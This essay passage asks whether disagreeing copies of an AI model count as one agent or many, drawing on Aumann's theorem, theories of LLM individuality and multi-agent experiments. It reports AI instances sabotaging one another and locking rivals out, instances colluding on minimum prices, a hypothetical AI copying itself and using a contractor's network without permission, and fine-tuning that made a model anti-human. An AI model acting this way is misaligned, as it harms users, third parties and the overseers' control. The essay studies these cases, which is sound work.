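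Deference alone doesn't make many people one person. Evnine gives the example of Catholics, who take the Pope as an expert on faith and morals, yet nobody thinks that they and the Pope are one person. His ranking is meant for changes of mind over time, like the woman's between January and March. It doesn't help when two robots form opinions at the same time, because neither is the other's later self. If A3 and A4 disagree about a flower at noon, they need some other reason for one to defer to the other.

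### What a standing disagreement would show

Two parties can sometimes reach agreement without either being the expert. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must have the same credence in a claim if

1. they started with the same probabilities, before either had any evidence
2. each has revised those probabilities correctly in light of her own evidence
3. their current credences in the claim are common knowledge, so that each knows both, knows that the other knows both, and so on without end.

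The theorem also assumes that each knows what kinds of evidence the other might have received. They don't need to have the same evidence or share it. Suppose one of four cables has a fault, with each equally likely, and a ship and a robot want to know whether the fault is in either cable 1 or cable 4. The ship's sensor shows whether the fault is in the first two cables or the last two. The robot can test only cable 4. Each knows what the other can detect.

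The fault is in cable 1. The ship knows only that it is in 1 or 2, so its credence that the fault is in 1 or 4 is 1/2. The robot has ruled out only 4, so its credence is 1/3. When they announce these numbers, the robot learns nothing at first, because the ship would have said 1/2 whichever pair its sensor had picked out. But the ship learns that the fault is not in cable 4. If its sensor had picked out 3 and 4, it would now know that the fault was in 3, and its credence would fall to 0. So when the ship says 1/2 again, the robot can work out that the fault is in 1 or 2, and its own credence rises to 1/2.

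The proof starts with all the possibilities that the parties' common knowledge leaves open. If we group them by the evidence the ship would have, its credence in the claim is x in every group, so the claim's probability across all the possibilities must also be x. If we group the same possibilities by the robot's evidence, its credence is always y, so that probability must also be y, which means x equals y.

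In the bridge example, the ship and the five bodies exchanged their evidence and still disagreed. If the theorem's other conditions hold, they must have started from different assumptions, failed to share something, or reasoned badly. Any of these could also happen within one agent.

Suppose the ship starts with a credence of 1/3 that the bridge is safe, the bodies start with 1/2, and both get evidence that is four times as likely if the bridge is safe as if it isn't. The ship's odds go from 1:2 to 4:2, and the bodies' odds go from 1:1 to 4:1. Their credences are now about 0.67 and 0.8, although they have the same evidence and neither has made a mistake. But one person can also have two starting points, as the geologist does when she asks how old the canyon is, and two robots with the same starting assumptions may still pursue different goals.

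Perhaps the two sides didn't share everything, and neither noticed. The bodies can send their record of the crossing, but it may omit how the planks felt under a heavy load. Such a gap doesn't necessarily make them separate agents, because a single mind can also fail to bring its information together. Egan's friend knew that the power was out when he went upstairs to turn on his computer. Sharing everything doesn't necessarily make them one agent either, since two detectives can share every page of a file and still be two people.

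Or one side may have reasoned badly, as Danny did when he got 12 and 15 for the same problem. His mistake didn't make him two students, and he and Janice would still be separate students even if they both stopped making mistakes.

An engineer could investigate why the robots disagreed by looking for missing evidence, checking each side's calculations and comparing their starting probabilities. She could do this without deciding how many agents there were. To decide that, she would also have to find out what the ship and the bodies were trying to do, and whether the bodies' opinion about the bridge could make them act against the ship's plans.

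## Are copies of one AI model that disagree one agent or many?

The ship and its 200 bodies are imaginary, but AI companies already run many copies of one system at once. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. A company can load the same weights onto thousands of computers and run a huge number of conversations at once. Each running copy is called an instance, and two instances can give conflicting answers to the same question.

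Copies of one model may disagree because they have read different things. If one user gives a copy an engineer's report that a bridge is sound, and another user gives a second copy a description of a flood, the two copies may well disagree about the bridge, as the ship and the five bodies did before they shared their evidence.

Chance can also make them differ. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random in line with those probabilities. Suppose that two instances get exactly the same question, and both give "safe" a probability of 0.7 and "unsafe" a probability of 0.3. The chance that their answers conflict is

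2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

Two instances that answer the same question differently only because of random sampling probably do not hold different opinions. A woman who is 70% confident that a bridge is safe, and who lets a weighted coin choose her answer, may say "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday without changing her mind. The probability a model assigns to a word need not match its confidence in a claim, but the two instances had the same opinion, whatever it was, before the words were sampled. Sampling can still start a disagreement, because each instance reads its own answer as part of the conversation. If both are asked about the bridge, the one that said "yes" may then plan a route over it while the other plans a detour.

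### What is a user talking to?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers credits language models with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which a system has if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes and wants things. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that we will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. But we can ask how many holders two conflicting quasi-beliefs have without deciding that first.

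*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the four main candidates Chalmers considers for the thing we talk to. One is the model itself, meaning the weights and the design of the program. He rejects it because a model is abstract and could exist without ever being run. It also stays the same during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to picks up new information. And a model behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. If the model were the individual, two instances that gave conflicting answers would be one individual disagreeing with itself.

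Another candidate is the physical instance, the hardware that runs the model. Servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive messages in one conversation, and on this view the user would be talking to three individuals in turn. A single chip can also handle several conversations at once. Whether two conflicting answers came from one individual would then depend on which machines happened to be free.

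A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation. It remains the same instance if the hardware changes, just as a phone call remains the same call when the phone switches masts. If each virtual instance is an individual, conflicting answers in two conversations are a disagreement between two individuals. If an instance calls a bridge safe early in a conversation and unsafe later, one individual has changed its mind.

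A chatbot service may switch a conversation from its standard model to one that reasons at greater length, which creates a second virtual instance. Chalmers therefore prefers to treat the thread as the individual. A thread is a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. It lasts through the whole conversation, so a change of model may change its views but does not make it a different individual. Two threads are still two individuals, even if they run on the same weights and start with the same words.

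### Does anything last through a conversation?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a conversation with a chatbot lasts long enough to be an individual. He compares the conversation to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor reads a transcript of the previous visits, but that doesn't make them all one doctor.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries forward much more than a transcript. As it processes each word, it stores intermediate results and consults them when it processes later words. They calculate that a model called Llama 3 70B, which has 8 of the relevant mechanisms in each of 80 layers, has

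8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

links to the previous 100 words when it chooses the next one. Some of the stored results look like intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and then shaped the words that led up to it.

A different model can't use these stored results. It has to process the transcript and compute its own, and it may end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models probably contains two minds in succession, so they favour the virtual instance over the thread. When the same model moves to another server, it usually rebuilds almost the same results, and they see no need for a new mind there. They concede that this is open to argument, because brain surgery could conceivably replace a person's mental states just as suddenly, and that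 concession helps the thread view. A writer who forgot her plan for a line and used her notes to finish it differently would still be the same writer, so losing a few plans can't be enough to make a second mind. The case for two minds depends on how much else the new model replaces.

### Personas

The same model can also behave like different characters. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. AI companies train their models to adopt the persona of a helpful assistant, but other personas can appear. When researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it also began giving violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code.

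Such changes seem to have a fairly simple basis inside the model. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity, known as persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Strengthening one of these patterns makes the model show more of the trait in almost any conversation. One team had models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and found that in one model only four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in activity between roles.

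Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding that a model's internal signal for whether a claim is true depends on which persona is active. One set of weights could then treat a claim as true in one persona and false in another, much as Lewis had one map for the street and another for the train. Ordinary role-play seems shallower. A model playing Charles Darwin largely keeps its usual representations of what is true, so Darwin's opinions are more like an actor's lines than a second set of beliefs.

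Beckmann and Butlin use these findings to propose two more candidates. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a single conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery that produces one persona, and it is the same mind in every conversation where that persona appears. The number of minds behind two conflicting answers then depends on both the view and the case:

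| What the individual is | Two conversations, same model and persona | One conversation, before and after a change of model | One conversation, before and after a change of persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One | Two | One |
| Physical instance | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware |
| Virtual instance | Two | Two | One |
| Thread | Two | One | One |
| Instance-persona | Two | Two | Two |
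| Model-persona | One | Two | Two |

The conflict is self-disagreement where the table has "one" and a disagreement between two individuals where it has "two", even if one of them took over from the other halfway through a conversation.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona lasts through a conversation. They used a conversation that had drawn the model Qwen 3 32B into a persona that claims to be conscious. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the results it had stored while writing its earlier answers, moving them slightly towards the assistant persona, but left the transcript unchanged. This time it called itself a language model in all ten answers. This suggests that the persona persists partly through the stored results, though they describe the experiment as preliminary.

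The same stored results are also a problem for the instance-persona view. When the persona changes, the new one can still draw on everything from earlier in the conversation, so what this view counts as a new mind starts with another mind's memories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally count him as one man who changed. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the virtual instance and their two persona views.

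If the assistant is one mind in every conversation, as the model-persona view holds, it may tell one user that a bridge is safe and, at the same time, tell another that it isn't. Neither conversation has access to the other, so the mind can't detect the conflict or repair it, whereas Lewis could have noticed that his two maps clashed. Judged by rational unity, or by how closely their opinions interact, the two conversations look much more like two agents than one.

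### Counting by goals

Lawyers have a practical reason to count AIs. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI improve a slow internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a cluster of small, cheap ones. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The original and its copies might be one agent because they started out identical, or 18 because each has its own task and memory.

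Tracing each of an AI's actions to a human owner may be enough to hold somebody responsible. Arbel and colleagues think the law will also have to deter AIs directly, because AIs will increasingly make decisions that no human has reviewed. A penalty deters an AI only if it interferes with the AI's own goals, so they want to define each agent as a stable entity with a distinct and coherent set of goals.

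They use the example of twins called Anna and Betty (a different Anna from the one selling her house). If each twin cares only for herself, they count as two agents. If each is content when either of them succeeds, they count as one. Suppose both apply for the same job, and each thinks she would do better at the interview. If they only care that one of them gets the job, they disagree about how to reach a shared goal and are still one agent. If each wants the job for herself, they are two agents even if they agree about who will do better. On this test, those who disagree are separate agents only if their goals conflict.

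The test goes too far as a general account of agency. Two nurses may both want only for a patient to recover, and each may be happy for the other to bring it about. They are still two agents, because each forms her own view of the patient and can act on it while the other is asleep. The test makes more sense as a guide for lawmakers, because a penalty that made recovery less likely would give both nurses a reason to change what they do, whichever nurse received it.

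It is also hard to apply to AIs. They can copy themselves, split, merge and disappear, and the members of a swarm may share all, some or none of their goals. An AI's goals come from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and Arbel and colleagues point out that no human fully controls or observes all of these. Investigators might have to infer the goals from behaviour, but in the story about the internet connection, the small models had stopped running months before anyone asked about them.

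Arbel and colleagues suggest creating agents that are easier to count. AIs would run a new kind of company, called an A-corp, with human owners and its own money and computing power. An AI would need the company's digital certificate to act for it. Managers would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's money, and badly organised companies would go bankrupt. The surviving companies should therefore each pursue one coherent set of goals. This is a prediction, but it fits Pettit's account of how a group becomes an agent. Like the workers in Pettit's example who disagreed about the electrical guard, the AIs inside an A-corp could disagree about almost anything and the company could still act on one view.

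### How often do repeated runs differ?

In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) built teams of a manager, three coders and an executor, all using the same small model. Each team tried a set of short programming problems five times. Two attempts at a problem matched if both were correct or if both failed with the same type of error. With a LLaMA model, 24% of pairs matched, compared with 28% for InternLM and 71% for Qwen.

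A low figure here doesn't mean that a team kept contradicting itself. The InternLM team solved only 5% of the problems, so most of its mismatched attempts were different ways of being wrong. The Qwen team solved 71%. If it had had the same independent 71% chance on every attempt, then even if all its failures had been of one type, the share of matching pairs would have been only

0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59

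The observed figure is higher, which suggests that the team tended to succeed or fail on the same problems each time. One person's repeated guesses also have correlated errors, but such errors don't make the five attempts the work of one agent.

### When 16 agree and 64 split

Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, showed each instance of a model a different small piece of a hidden flag, which the instances had to identify together. In the version most relevant to copies, every instance ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One instance at a time sent another a message naming a country, and each instance remembered up to eight of the messages it received. Groups ranged from 4 to 128 instances.

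The instances were most accurate on average in groups of 16. In a typical game with the French flag, a group of four did not have enough evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Peru's flag has red and white vertical stripes, so a piece of the French flag with no blue can look Peruvian. Across many games, larger groups were less likely to agree on a wrong answer and more likely to divide into camps. Pavlova and Tanaka counted a group as divided if no country had 85% support and at least two had 25% each.

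They explain the camps with a simple model. Some instances see a piece that makes them stick to the right country, some see one that makes them stick to the wrong one, and the rest copy what they hear. Suppose the chances are 29%, 16% and 55%, which is close to one of their examples. The chance that nobody in the group sticks to Peru is then

0.84⁴ ≈ 50% for 4 instances

0.84¹⁶ ≈ 6% for 16 instances

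and about 1 in 70,000 for 64. Once both kinds of stubborn instance are present, neither can convert the other. If the undecided are equally ready to copy either answer, a large group settles at about 29/(29 + 16) = 64% for France and 36% for Peru. This explains the split but not the fall in accuracy. To reproduce that, Pavlova and Tanaka add that undecided instances may lean towards the wrong country when their evidence is unclear.

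Pavlova gives a different explanation in an interview with Engelland (*What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, 2026). She compares the instances to people in a large crowd, who mostly talk to those who already agree with them. This explanation fits the experiment less well, because the game chose speakers and listeners at random.

The instances split into camps because of what they saw and heard. In a game with eight instances and the German flag, Pavlova and Tanaka replaced one instance's piece with a more informative one, and the share of correct final answers rose from 25% to 100%. A single person who looked at the pieces one by one might also waver between France and Peru. On the thread view, the 64 instances were already 64 individuals before any of them mentioned Peru. By the goal test, they may have been one agent throughout, since they all had the task of naming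 the same flag.

### Copies with different goals

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes an experiment that gave three instances of the same model incompatible tasks. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models and let the instances work for up to four hours.

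Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which the instances stood down or found another solution they all accepted. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one instance locking the others out or did not end.

Under the goal test, the number of agents here depends on how we describe their goals. Each instance wanted the program in a particular language, and these goals conflicted, so the instances look like three agents with the same weights. But each may also have wanted to do what the people in charge really wanted, a goal all three could have shared. In many of the truces, they explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, as we would expect if they shared that broader goal. Three rival builders given contradictory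 orders might do the same, however, so a truce is not enough to show that the instances were one agent.

Instances in the Flag Game shared a task and split into camps without fighting, whereas instances given conflicting tasks fought. The difference in tasks may explain this, but the flag players could only exchange messages, so they had no means of sabotage. A fairer test would give instances the same goal and shared control of a program, and let them disagree about how to achieve that goal.

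Cooperation does not make several instances into one agent either. Anthropic also had between three and eight instances sell goods in competition, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They cooperated because it was profitable, like the versions of Anna and Betty who care only for themselves.

### Copies that are too alike

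Instances in the same situation often make the same choice. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 instances started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their separate drafts of the code the same name. In another, instances shared a limited system for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Such uniform behaviour is in some ways evidence against a single mind, though it could easily be taken as a sign of one. A person with several jobs to run decides which should go ahead and holds the others back, rather than joining the queue thousands of times and blocking her own way. The instances had very similar dispositions, but nothing coordinated their plans. The Flag Game researcher Hidenori Tanaka told Engelland that ten versions of himself would vote the same way, but that this would make them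 poor checks on one another.

A better sign of unity is whether the group can use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four instances a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they shared favoured the worse option, but each instance also had facts of its own that together favoured the better one. A single instance with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After discussion, a majority of the group chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models.

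So four copies of most of these models reasoned much worse together than one copy did alone. The four had all the information between them, but their discussion didn't lead them to use it in making the choice. If causal integration is what unites an agent, this is a reason to count four agents, though a weaker one for Mythos 5 than for the other models. We could not have learned this from the groups' votes alone, because a group that unanimously picked the worse candidate had integrated its information no better than one that split three to one.
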